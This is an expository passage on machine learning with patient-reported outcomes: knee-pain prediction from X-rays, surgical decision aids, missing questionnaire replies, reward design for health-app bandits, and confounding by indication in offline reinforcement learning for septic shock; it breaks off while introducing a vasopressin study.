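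Pierson and colleagues also retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, and the others accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. Pierson and colleagues concluded that diverse training data helps a network learn features that matter in underserved patients' knees. But diverse data could also help a network learn to recognise race. The network trained without Black patients can't have learned that they report more pain, so the share of the gap it accounted for, about a fifth, is a safer estimate than 43%. That estimate may be too low, because this network also had less chance to learn about damage that is more common in Black patients.

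The part of the signal that radiologists can't name is the most interesting and the hardest to check. The 19 graded features explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and controlling for them hardly changed the slope between predicted and reported pain. The remaining variation could come from damage that radiologists don't yet grade or from a shortcut nobody has thought of. Pierson and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which features the network used.

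Even a real feature of the knee might result from pain rather than cause it. Someone with a sore knee may put less weight on it during the X-ray, or use it less for years, and either could change the image.

The X-rays probably contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, and some of the racial gap probably comes from the knee. But "the pain is in the knee" is too strong, because the network's predictions left more than half of the gap unexplained, and some of the part they did explain may come from shortcuts.

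### Later models of knee pain

The Dartmouth group had built its own pain model before the beer experiment. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues trained networks on more than 50,000 single-knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around the joint to remove artefacts left by the different sites. R squared was 0.14, close to Pierson's 0.16, which suggests that most of the predictive power didn't come from markers at the edge of the image. Because both studies used the same dataset, this is only a partial replication.

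Their best AUC for pain was 0.78, for scores below 40, which isn't far above the 0.73 for avoiding beer. The network's 95.5% accuracy at predicting which knees would score below 50 is also misleading, because the network identified only 4 of the 472 that did. Predicting that no knee would score below 50 would have been slightly more accurate.

The network did better with some of the cases that puzzle surgeons. Of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, it flagged 404 as painful. At the other end of the scale, it identified only 13 of the 88 knees with a grade of 4 and little pain. Hill and colleagues argue that a model like theirs sets a lower limit on how much pain comes from the structure of the knee, and that better scans will raise it. This would be true if the network used only structure, but their later work gives reason to doubt that it does.

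A test in other patients would be more informative. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) covers 83,011 patients, of whom 40.4% are Black. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues used 17,157 of them, with pain ratings from 0 to 10 that staff had collected during ordinary care. Their models' predictions were typically off by about 2.5 points, and the errors were similar across racial groups. However, the researchers didn't test how much of a racial gap in pain the predictions accounted for. That might be hard to test in these patients, because pain scores differed little between the groups.

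Other researchers have tried to predict whether pain will get worse. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* reports that Guan and colleagues (2022) defined worsening as a rise of at least 9 points over 48 months on the pain scale of WOMAC, another osteoarthritis questionnaire. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* reports that combining X-rays with clinical risk factors gave better predictions than either alone.

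The same review describes a model by Chang and colleagues that used MRI to distinguish painful from painless knees, with an AUC of 0.808. Most of the regions it highlighted showed effusion-synovitis, which is excess fluid and inflammation of the joint lining. Highlighting these regions is more useful than giving an unexplained score, because inflammation is a plausible cause of pain that a doctor can look for. The model used a network that compares two images directly. If both images come from one person, race, income and body weight are the same for both knees, which removes many of the shortcuts the model could take.

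Most deep learning research on knee osteoarthritis progression still depends on one dataset. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviewed 33 studies published up to June 2026 and found that 97% had trained models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, while only 27% had tested them on outside data. Just two studies defined progression purely by worsening symptoms. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC (0.87), but surgery also depends on access to care, so a patient who can't afford a knee replacement would be counted as not having progressed, even if their symptoms had worsened.

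### Predicting who improves after surgery

About one in five patients don't improve meaningfully after a knee replacement, according to *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025). To identify these patients before surgery, developers train models to predict whether a patient's PROM score will rise by at least the minimal important difference.

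Joint Insights, the commercial tool that Jayakumar's group tested, was trained on data from over 700,000 people who had had the operation. It uses age, sex, smoking, body mass index, other illnesses, recent hospital visits and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. It also uses two patient-reported measures, mental health and the score on KOOS JR, a short form of KOOS for joint replacement. On separate validation data, its AUC was 0.77 for predicting benefit and 0.72 for predicting complications.

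That is better than guessing, but some of the advantage may come from arithmetic. If the threshold is a rise of more than 15 points, as in the 2025 trial, nobody who starts at 85 or above can reach it. Patients who fill in their first questionnaire during an unusually bad week also tend to improve whatever the surgeon does. A model can learn both patterns from the starting score without learning much about surgery.

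Smaller models have other problems. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* used patients from a single academic centre and had no outside data for validation, which it attributes to the difficulty of sharing private records. Its thresholds came from earlier research because its own patients weren't asked whether they felt better, so some of those labelled as failures may have been happy with their new knee.

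*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of whether Joint Insights helps patients. The participants were 129 people with advanced osteoarthritis at a clinic in Texas. Both groups received educational material. The intervention group also answered questions about their preferences and received a personal report with their estimated chances of benefit and complications, which the surgeon discussed with them.

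The main outcome was the quality of the decision process, which patients rated immediately after the appointment. The average rating was 68.9 out of 100 with the tool and 48.8 without it. This is a large difference, but the score is closer to a rating of the consultation than to a measure of health. Patients answered questions such as how much they and the surgeon discussed the options, and the report gave them more to discuss.

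The health result was less impressive. After four to six months, KOOS JR had improved by 4.9 points more in the intervention group (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 9.0). More of this group had surgery (23% against 12%), though the difference could be due to chance, and adjusting for surgery didn't remove the benefit. Patients and surgeons knew who had received the report, and surgeons may have put more effort into those consultations. The analysis left out 16 of the 145 people randomised, some because they hadn't completed the follow-up questionnaire. The intervention group also got the preference questions, so the trial can't show that the predictions caused the difference in KOOS JR.

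The 2025 trial, with 201 patients at the same institution, again found better decision scores with the tool (84.4 against 71.4). KOOS JR was similar in the two groups after three months, but after six to nine months it averaged 69.5 with the tool and 47.0 without it. This 22.5-point gap is suspiciously large for a report that patients read before one appointment. Extra surgery can't explain it, because the knee replacement rate was only about 10 percentage points higher in the intervention group. Even if each operation added 40 points, the group's average would rise by only 4.

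Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients became more engaged and stuck to their treatment plans. That may have helped a little, but to explain the results it would have to work about as well as surgery, since intervention patients had very similar outcomes with and without an operation. Staff collected the questionnaires in person or by telephone, and neither they nor the patients were blind to who had used the tool, which could have influenced the answers. Bansback and colleagues tested a similar aid with individual predictions in two trials. In the first, patients made better decisions, mainly because they knew more. In the second, there was no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life. The evidence seems to show that these tools improve conversations about treatment, but not yet that they improve knee outcomes.

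The tool predicts only one of the two outcomes a patient needs to compare. Its model was trained on data from people who had surgery, so it can estimate how someone will feel after a knee replacement but not how they would feel after a year of physiotherapy. A patient with a better predicted outcome may therefore gain less from surgery. Suppose the tool gives one patient an 80% chance of meaningful improvement and another a 50% chance. If physiotherapy would give the first patient a 75% chance and the second 10%, surgery adds 5 percentage points for the first and 40 for the second.

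Pierson's network is even less suited to guiding treatment, because it predicts how much a knee hurts now. Two knees with the same predicted pain may need different treatments, and as Pierson and colleagues note, no trial has shown that the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. Adding the records of people who had physiotherapy would not be enough to compare the treatments reliably, because of confounding by indication.

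## Reports that never arrive

Pierson and colleagues removed incomplete records before training, so their knee-pain networks learned only from patients who had filled in their questionnaires. This practice is common and does little harm if the excluded patients resemble the rest. In routine care, though, patients who don't fill in their questionnaires are often the majority.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has surveyed people having hip and knee replacements since 2009, before the operation and again about six months later. In the programme's first year, 85% of those who completed the first questionnaire also returned the second, according to *Factors associated with non-response in routine use of patient reported outcome measures* (Hutchings, Neuburger and colleagues, 2012). By 2024/25 only about half did, based on the rounded counts in *[MI] Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs)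 in England, Final 2024/25 data*.

| Operation and year | Operations | Replies before | Replies after | Replies after, share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip, 2015/16 | 77,000 | 67,000 | 50,000 | 65% |
| Hip, 2024/25 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 33% |
| Knee, 2015/16 | 84,000 | 81,000 | 59,000 | 70% |
| Knee, 2024/25 | 116,000 | 75,000 | 35,000 | 30% |

Some of the fall may be due to the NHS's trouble processing the data on old computer systems. Many patients are also missing from the data because, before surgery, the hospital didn't give them the first questionnaire or they declined it. Missing answers after surgery are more worrying, because the result of the operation can affect who answers the second questionnaire.

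US figures are no better. YNHHSC/CORE's *Clinician-Level and Clinician Group-Level Total Hip Arthroplasty and Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2021) describes a measure a Yale group developed for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Of 77,661 eligible hip and knee replacements, 25% had complete data and 53% had none. Medicare now requires hospitals to submit complete data for at least half of eligible patients. According to Berlin, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Low participation in voluntary period for patient-reported outcome performance measures*, a hospital with $100 million in annual Medicare claims would lose about $1 million a year for missing that threshold. Only 101 of 2,920 hospitals reported data in the voluntary trial period.

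Response rates depend a lot on how hard a hospital tries to collect reports. Among Dutch hospitals, rates three months after a hip replacement ranged from 2 to 95%, according to *What is the minimum response rate on patient-reported outcome measures*. An international group of joint registries advises a minimum of 60%, but the same paper notes that no scientific evidence supports it.

### Why patients don't reply

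Patients most often fail to return questionnaires for mundane reasons, such as not receiving them. In *Loss to patient-reported outcome measure follow-up after hip arthroplasty and knee arthroplasty*, researchers at a UK teaching hospital telephoned 259 people who hadn't returned a questionnaire one year after surgery. They reached 174, of whom 125 said they had never received it or didn't remember it. Another 18 had forgotten to fill it in. Two said they hadn't responded because they were too dissatisfied, and one because they were very satisfied. In 278 interviews for *Evaluating non-responders of a survey in the Swedish fracture register*, 32% of patients hadn't received the survey, 23% lacked time, 9% were ill and 1% were unhappy with their care.

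These figures probably understate illness and language problems, because a telephone interview misses many people who have them. Some patients may also prefer not to tell a hospital that they are unhappy with it. The reasons differ in sicker groups. *Adapting patient experience measurement to care trajectory* gives reasons for all 29 patients at a brain metastases clinic who didn't complete a survey. Nine had died, deteriorated or become cognitively impaired.

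Access also affects who responds. *Sociodemographic and Clinical Factors Associated With Response* (Sylla, Stern and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,138 US patients for a year after they chose joint surgery. Only 32% replied to emails alone, but 82% replied once staff had also telephoned. Black patients and people with less education were more likely to need a call.

It is less clear whether patients who don't reply do worse. Hutchings's group found that 81% of people with the worst hips before surgery replied afterwards, compared with 89% of those with the best. Mercier, Galivanche and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems survey response rates*, found that whether patients returned even a satisfaction survey depended on how they had fared after knee surgery. But Sylla's patients had similar scores whether or not they needed a call. Zini and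 Banfi (2021), in *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures*, describe two studies in which late responders did worse, and five that contacted non-responders and had conflicting results.

Singh-Benning, Penfold and colleagues conclude in *National PROMs data and the National Joint Registry* that the collected scores probably apply to everyone. Only about 40% of more than a million NHS patients had complete, linked data, but the others had similar demographics, death rates and rates of repeat surgery. However, death and repeat surgery are poor measures of everyday pain, and patients who answered only the first questionnaire had started with worse knees (a median score of 15 out of 48, against 19). The bias is probably modest for average scores after joint replacement, but this is weak evidence that it would be modest for other diseases, or when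 comparing treatments that affect who replies.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a reply depends on.

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance is the same whatever the patient's traits or health. A server fault that deletes every tenth questionnaire would do this.
- Data are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded information. Younger knee patients might reply less often than older ones, but among patients of the same age, those in pain reply as often as those without it.
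- Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the unseen value after accounting for everything recorded. A patient may be too exhausted to report their exhaustion, or feel so well that they forget about the survey.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(reply | recorded data, outcome) = P(reply | recorded data)

The data can't show whether this holds, because checking it would require the outcomes of people who didn't reply.

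Missing replies can make the worse treatment look better. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to treatment A and 1,000 to treatment B. A helps 50% of its patients and B helps 55%. With A, 80% of the patients who were helped reply, but only 50% of those who weren't. With B, 60% of each group reply. Among the patients who reply, A helped 62% (400 of 650) and B helped 55% (330 of 600).

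| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 500 | 550 |
| Helped and replied | 400 | 330 |
| Not helped and replied | 250 | 270 |
| Success among replies | 61.5% | 55% |

B is the better treatment, but A appears to beat it by 6.5 points. Both treatments meet the registries' 60% minimum. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but still wrongly favor A.

### Repairs and their assumptions

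Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to replies from the kinds of patients who seldom reply. If one in four patients with certain traits replies, each reply counts for four people. The method assumes that data are missing at random, that the model of who replies is correct, and that every kind of patient has some chance of replying.

This barely helps in the example. Suppose half the patients on A are older, and A helps 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones. Then 68% of the older patients and 62% of the younger ones reply. Weighting by age lowers A's apparent success rate from 61.5% to 61.1%, far from the true 50%, because within each age group, patients who were helped are still more likely to reply.

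The Medicare measure uses weights based on each patient's chance of having complete data, which YNHHSC/CORE estimated from age, sex, race, deprivation, complications and other recorded factors. Weighting changed surgeons' average improvement rate only from 64.2% to 64.1%. The change could be this small because non-response didn't bias the results, or because the recorded factors missed the real reason for it. The group also found almost no correlation between the chance of replying and the part of the outcome its model couldn't explain, but it could only calculate this for patients whose outcomes it had.

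Multiple imputation replaces each missing score with a plausible value, drawn from a model of patients with similar data. Researchers repeat this many times, analyse each completed dataset and average the results. The variation between datasets adds to the margin of error. The standard version also assumes that data are missing at random and that the imputation model is right. If the model used only age, the estimate of A's success would again be about 61.1%.

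Gomes, Gutacker and colleagues (2015) applied imputation to 71,821 NHS hip replacements, 48% of which had incomplete data, in *Addressing Missing Data in Patient‐Reported Outcome Measures (PROMS)*. Imputation lowered the average score after surgery only slightly, from 38.1 to 37.3 out of 48. But the number of hospitals clearly below average rose from 20 to 32, mainly because counting all of a hospital's patients made its result look more certain. In cancer, *The role of the estimand framework in the analysis of patient-reported outcomes* reports that imputation slightly lowered the estimated average quality of life among living patients, as one would expect if people whose disease was progressing replied less often.

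Joint models can allow for data that are missing not at random. They fit one equation for the patient's scores over time and another for when the patient stops replying, with a hidden quantity in both, such as how fast the patient is getting worse. Joint models assume that this quantity explains the whole link between the patient's health and when they stop replying, and that both equations have the right form. They also need several reports per patient, so they would be of little use for A and B, where each patient reports once.

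Following up a random sample of non-responders is better because it collects new information. In the example, A has 350 non-responders. If researchers telephone 70 of them at random, they should find about 20 whom A helped. Each represents five non-responders, so the estimated total is 400 + 100 = 500, which is correct. For B, researchers who call 80 of the 400 non-responders should find 44 successes, giving an estimated total of 330 + 220 = 550. B is now correctly ahead, although with so few calls chance could still shift the gap by about 5 points either way.

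Telephoning a sample of non-responders corrects for missing reports only if nearly all of them answer, and if they give the same answers by telephone as they would have in writing. Neither can be taken for granted. The UK hospital never reached 68 of the 151 hip patients who had not responded, and those 68 had started with worse hips. Four of the studies that Zini and Banfi reviewed found better scores in telephone interviews than in questionnaires people filled in alone. This effect could hide a real difference between responders and non-responders.

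Even so, the calls narrowed the range of possible answers. Before them, the share of hip patients satisfied with their surgery could have been anywhere from 71%, if every silent patient was dissatisfied, to 94%, if every one was satisfied. Afterwards the range was 82 to 93%. (These are satisfaction ratings, so the patients' pain and function could still have differed.)

Sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. If B's non-responders did as well as its responders, A stays ahead only if it helped at least 43% of its own non-responders. Researchers wouldn't know that the true figure is 29%, but they could see that A's lead depends on a guess. The analysis is still reliable only if the range of guesses they try includes one close to the truth.

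Gomes and colleagues did a version of this for the NHS data. They assumed that each extra point on the hip score raised the odds of replying by about 10%, which makes the odds 2.7 times as high for a patient who scores 10 points higher. Under this assumption, the number of hospitals clearly below average rose from 32 to 40. They also noted that a hospital that expects poor results has little reason to chase replies, because a small sample makes a poor result harder to distinguish from chance.

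### Silence in a reward

A system that learns from patients' reports can respond to the same incentive without anyone intending it. Many health apps use a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses an action based on data about the patient and updates its policy when a reward arrives. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) lists missing values among the five main difficulties of running a contextual bandit in a trial.

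Suppose an exercise app chooses between two plans for knee pain. The gentle plan helps 60% of its users, and 90% reply whether or not it helped them. The demanding plan helps 40%. Of the people it helps, 90% reply, but only 20% of the others do, because most of them delete the app. Among those who reply, the demanding plan has a 75% success rate and the gentle plan 60%, so an app that ignores missing replies will choose the demanding plan.

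A researcher who made this mistake in a one-off analysis would reach one wrong conclusion, but the app also acts on that conclusion. It gives the demanding plan to more people and drives more of them away, while the replies it still receives continue to make the plan look like the right choice.

The table shows the average reward per patient, as a percentage, under several rules.

| Score for a missing reply | A | B | Gentle | Demanding |
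|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 50 | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| Ignore it | 61.5 | 55 | 60 | 75 |
| Count as failure | 40 | 33 | 54 | 36 |
| Count as half a success | 57.5 | 53 | 59 | 62 |
| Estimate from a random follow-up | 50 | 55 | 60 | 40 |

Counting silence as failure fixes the app but not the comparison of A and B. A has 70 more reported successes and only 50 fewer silent patients, so giving every silent patient the same score, anywhere from failure to success, still leaves A ahead. The silent patients on A differ from those on B, so each group needs its own follow-up.

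Counting missing reports as failures also penalises a treatment that works so well that patients lose interest in the survey, and it rewards reminders that produce replies without improving anyone's health. It is still a safer default than ignoring missing reports, because driving an unhappy patient away can never raise the reward.

*Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (2020) proposes grouping cases by their recorded traits and estimating a missing reward from similar cases. This beat the standard method on several real datasets and lets the system learn from every patient. But like other imputation methods, it will make a plan look too good if unhappy patients leave, because it estimates their rewards from the remaining patients with the same traits.

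On the day a report is due, a system can't tell whether a missing reply is late or will never arrive. Researchers nevertheless usually treat delayed and missing responses as separate problems, according to *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* (2022).

When the reason for a missing report is known, it is a better guide to handling the gap than any blanket rule. *Statistical analysis plan for the PRO B study*, written for a German breast cancer trial of weekly monitoring, treats a gap as missing at random if the patient answers the next survey. If she was too ill to answer or had died, the plan assigns the worst-case value. A learning system could do the same if staff recorded why patients stopped replying, though this would take some effort.

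### Patients who die

Reports missing because a patient died need to be handled separately from other missing reports. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* explains that a living patient who skips a questionnaire has a quality of life that nobody recorded, whereas quality of life after death is undefined. Imputation therefore has no true score to estimate for a patient who has died.

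Averaging only the survivors' scores is also misleading. Suppose all 100 patients on one treatment survive, and their scores average 60 out of 100. Among 100 similar patients on a second treatment, the 20 sickest die. They would have averaged 30, so without them the average rises to 67.5, even though none of the survivors feels better than they would have on the first treatment. A system rewarded for that average would be trained to choose the second treatment, despite the deaths.

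SISAQOL, an international consortium that sets standards for analysing PROs in cancer trials, advises researchers not to expect assessments after death, because "a meaningful value for these observations will not exist". *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*, which quotes this guidance, adds that the consortium's recommended models are easy to apply only when death doesn't cut the data short. One of these models, a mixed model for repeated measurements, can in effect continue a dead patient's scores as if the patient had only stopped replying.

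The consortium's successor, SISAQOL-IMI, voted on its recommendations at yearly meetings and accepted those that won a two-thirds majority. *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* reports that the recommendations cover strategies for missing data and for intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and change what an outcome means or whether it exists. International guidance on drug trials requires researchers to choose a strategy for intercurrent events when they define the estimand, the exact effect a trial is meant to estimate. They have several options when the event is death.

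*What is an estimand* describes measuring quality of life only while the patient is alive, for instance by using the last score before death. This is a sensible measure for people near the end of life, but it has to be reported alongside survival because someone who feels well for two weeks and then dies can score higher than someone who lives for years with moderate pain.

Researchers can also estimate what the score would have been if the patient had lived. The same paper considers this reasonable only when few deaths are likely and the treatment isn't expected to affect them. The principal stratum approach compares only patients who would have survived on either treatment. This comparison is fair in principle, but it rests on more untestable assumptions because nobody can observe which patients these are.

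Medicare's joint-replacement measure excludes patients who die within 300 days. That exclusion is defensible for elective surgery, where death is rare and Medicare has a separate measure of complications, but the measure would be dangerous as the only reward for a learning system.

A composite outcome puts death and quality of life on one scale by giving death a score. *The impact of a digital joint school educational programme on post-operative outcomes* gave patients who died within 180 days a zero on EQ-5D, a general quality-of-life questionnaire. This keeps every patient in the analysis and is the easiest option to turn into a reward, but someone has to decide how bad death is compared with pain. EQ-5D scores can also fall below zero. At the UK hospital that telephoned patients who hadn't replied, a quarter of the hip patients who later failed to reply had scored −0.02 or lower before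 their operation. A system that used these scores as its reward would rate death as a better outcome for those patients than staying in their pre-operative condition.

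## Confounding by indication

Even if every patient returned every questionnaire, the answers could still be misleading about which treatments work. Doctors give the strongest painkillers to the people in the most pain, and a month later those people are often still in more pain than other patients. A system that compares the two groups without accounting for how much pain patients started in will treat strong painkillers as a cause of pain. This is called confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

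Confounding by indication does little harm when a model only forecasts how patients will feel under current practice, but it can make a model useless for choosing treatments.

### How a helpful treatment comes to look harmful

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a patient as the difference between two potential outcomes, the pain the patient would report with the treatment and the pain they would report without it. Nobody can observe both for the same patient. One is always missing, like the answers on the unreturned questionnaires, and a doctor's treatment decision determines which one.

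Suppose 2,000 patients rate their pain from 0 to 100, where higher is worse (the opposite of KOOS). Half have a mild condition and would report 30 without treatment. The other half have a severe one and would report 70. The treatment lowers any patient's score by 10 points, and doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average pain |
|---|---|---|---|
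| Treated | 200 patients at 20 | 800 patients at 60 | 52 |
| Untreated | 800 patients at 30 | 200 patients at 70 | 38 |

The treatment helps every patient, yet treated patients report 14 points more pain than untreated patients. Without treatment, the treated group would have averaged 62, which is 24 points worse than the untreated group, and the treatment closed 10 points of that gap. A system rewarded for low pain scores would learn from this comparison never to treat anyone.

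### Adjusting for severity

The simplest fix is to stratify, which means comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity. Among mild cases the difference is 20 − 30 = −10, and among severe cases it is 60 − 70 = −10. Averaging over the two groups gives the true effect. Stratifying works well with one or two traits, but with twenty traits most groups would contain hardly anyone.

Inverse-probability weighting copes better with many traits. The last section used it to correct for who replied, and here it corrects for who got the treatment. It needs each patient's propensity score, e, which is the chance that someone with their recorded traits receives the treatment. The formula for average pain with treatment is

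(1 ÷ N) × sum over treated patients of (pain ÷ e)

where N counts all the patients, treated or not. For average pain without treatment, the sum runs over the untreated patients and divides by 1 − e instead. In the example, the first sum is 200 × 20 ÷ 0.2 plus 800 × 60 ÷ 0.8, or 80,000, and dividing by 2,000 gives 40. The second is 800 × 30 ÷ 0.8 plus 200 × 70 ÷ 0.2, or 100,000, which gives 50. The difference is again −10.

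Weighting fails when some kinds of patient almost always or almost never get the treatment. If doctors treated only 1% of mild cases, each treated patient in that group would count as 100 people, and one unusual answer could swing the result. If they treated none, the data would contain no information about the treatment's effect on mild cases.

In outcome regression, researchers fit a model of pain from treatment and recorded traits, use it to predict both potential outcomes for every patient, and average the differences. This avoids extreme weights, but the model has to have the right form. If the records contain almost no untreated severe cases, the model will still predict outcomes for them by extrapolating from milder ones, and its output won't show that these predictions are guesses.

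Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts from the regression's predictions and adds a weighted correction for its errors:

average pain with treatment = average prediction + (1 ÷ N) × sum over treated patients of ((pain − prediction) ÷ e)

If the regression leaves out severity, it predicts 52 for every patient if treated. Treated mild cases are 32 points below this prediction and treated severe cases are 8 points above it. Weighting these errors with the correct propensity scores gives a correction of −12, which brings the estimate to the right answer of 40. If instead the regression is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the estimate is still right, because there are no errors for the bad weights to multiply. But if both models leave out severity, the method returns the original estimate of 14 points of harm. A trait missing from the records is missing from both models,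 so the method is less robust than the name "doubly robust" suggests.

All of these methods depend on one condition:

P(treatment | recorded data, potential outcomes) = P(treatment | recorded data)

Among patients with the same records, the doctor's choice of treatment must be unrelated to how each patient would have fared under each option. This has the same form as the missing-at-random condition, and the data can't confirm either one.

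### The complaint that nobody wrote down

That condition is especially hard to meet when the outcome is a patient's own report. For example, a doctor may offer an injection because a patient says their knee keeps them awake at night. The record may include the X-ray, the patient's age and the injection, but not the complaint. Because the complaint is an earlier value of the outcome itself, it is one of the strongest confounders possible.

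An X-ray grade is a poor substitute for severity. Suppose the record in the example doesn't include severity, only a grade that is high for 70% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. If researchers compare patients with the same grade, treatment still appears to add 11.4 points of pain, barely better than the 14 points before they accounted for grade. The treated and untreated groups would match perfectly on grade, which could easily reassure the researchers.

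The remedy is to collect a PROM before the decision, because a patient who has just learned they are getting an operation may already answer differently, as the women in the PRO B trial seem to have done. It also has to cover people who don't end up having the treatment. The NHS programme surveys only people who are due to have surgery, so it can't show how similar people fare without it.

Adjusting for one baseline score may not remove all the confounding. If the doctor chose the treatment by looking at the questionnaire, adjusting for that score is correct, even though the score is noisy. But some confounding remains if the doctor relied on a conversation that captured the patient's usual pain better than the questionnaire did.

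The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. An extreme score usually combines a real difference with some bad luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. When nobody's underlying condition changes,

expected next score = group average + reliability × (first score − group average)

If the group average is 50 and the reliability is 0.60, a patient who reports a pain score of 80 will report 68 next time, on average, without any treatment. People tend to see a doctor when their pain is at its worst, so an injection that does nothing would appear to reduce pain by 12 points, which is more than many minimal important differences. Comparing each patient with their own earlier score therefore makes useless treatments look effective. Comparing treated with untreated patients has the opposite effect of making useful treatments look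 bad, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel.

Matching patients on one noisy score doesn't fully solve confounding by indication, because patients' scores regress towards the average of their own group. Suppose treated patients come from a clinic where pain averages 60, and untreated patients from one where it averages 40. If a patient from each clinic reports 50, the treated patient's next score will average 54 and the untreated patient's 46, even if the treatment has no effect. Averaging three baseline reports with independent errors raises reliability from 0.6 to about 0.82 and cuts this 8-point gap to under 4. A few extra questionnaires before treatment may therefore help more than a more sophisticated statistical method afterwards.

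### Looking for the confounding that remains

Some errors come from how researchers set up a comparison. Suppose they compare people who completed six physiotherapy sessions with people who didn't. Patients who quit because their pain flared up after the second session are counted among those who didn't, so physiotherapy looks better than it is.

Target trial emulation is designed to prevent this. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments they will compare, when follow-up starts and how they will measure the outcome. Then they follow it as closely as the records allow. In the physiotherapy case, they would start follow-up at referral and keep patients who quit in the group they began in.

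The timing matters even more in intensive care. In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors give norepinephrine to raise it and may add a second drug, vasopressin. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* (2025) emulated a trial comparing vasopressin added within six hours with usual care. A careless analysis would sort patients by when they received vasopressin. Someone who died in the second hour, before receiving it, would count as a death under usual care, even if the doctors had planned to start it in the third hour. Emulation fixes this kind of mistake, but it can't supply a confounder that nobody recorded, and calling a study a "target trial" shouldn't give it the authority of a real trial.

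Researchers can sometimes detect hidden confounding with a negative control, which means repeating the analysis with an outcome that the treatment can't affect. An injection into the knee shouldn't change toothache, so if injected patients report more toothache a month later, they probably differed from the others all along, perhaps in how readily they report pain. This check works only if the suspected confounder also affects the control outcome, so comparing toothache wouldn't show whether the injected knees were in worse condition before treatment.

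Researchers can also use sensitivity analysis for confounding, as they do for missing replies. In the example with only an X-ray grade, the apparent harm disappears if treated patients would have been 11.4 points worse without treatment than untreated patients with the same grade. A difference that large is quite plausible given how doctors decide whom to inject, and the true figure in the example is 21.4. But the analysis gives only the threshold, and someone still has to judge whether the real difference exceeds it.

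### Policies learned from old records

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which is hard to justify on people in intensive care. Offline reinforcement learning uses stored records instead. The developers divide each hospital stay into steps. Every step has a state (what the record contains about the patient), an action (what the doctor did) and a reward. From these the system estimates a value, Q, for each action in each state:

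Q = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the best action at the next step

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The learned policy picks the action with the highest Q.

These estimates come from patients whose doctors chose that action. Unless the state includes everything relevant that the doctors knew, Q repeats the comparison of 52 with 38 at every step. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, call such a setting partially observable, meaning the system receives only incomplete or noisy information about the patient's true state.

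Rarely used actions cause another problem because their estimates rest on few patients. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate was high by luck. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) credits newer methods such as conservative Q-learning with making policies more stable and reliable. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support well. This sensibly keeps the policy closer to what doctors already do, but it doesn't protect against confounding in the estimates for common actions.

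Sepsis has been the best-known test case since 2018, when Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a model trained on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluid and blood-pressure medication. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the ones it recommended. Critics, including Omer Gottesman and colleagues, objected that such evaluations can be badly misleading.

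In the pain example, untreated patients average 38 points of pain and treated patients average 52. A policy of treating nobody therefore looks excellent by this test, because the patients whose care matched it have less pain. Yet all 2,000 patients would be worse off under that policy than if they were treated.

The same thing can happen with a rule that people wrote. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors had followed the protocol and 52.6% when they hadn't. The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the first group never needed that much norepinephrine, so doctors followed the protocol by not giving them vasopressin. In the second group, 38 of 57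 did need that much and got no vasopressin. The way the groups were defined therefore almost guaranteed that they would differ in severity. After adjustment for several measures of illness, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when doctors departed from the protocol, but de Nadal rightly warns that confounding by indication may explain this.

### The vasopressin study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues made a much larger and more careful attempt in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA in 2025. They used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a model that recommended each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with hourly measurements such as blood pressure. They then tested the resulting rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

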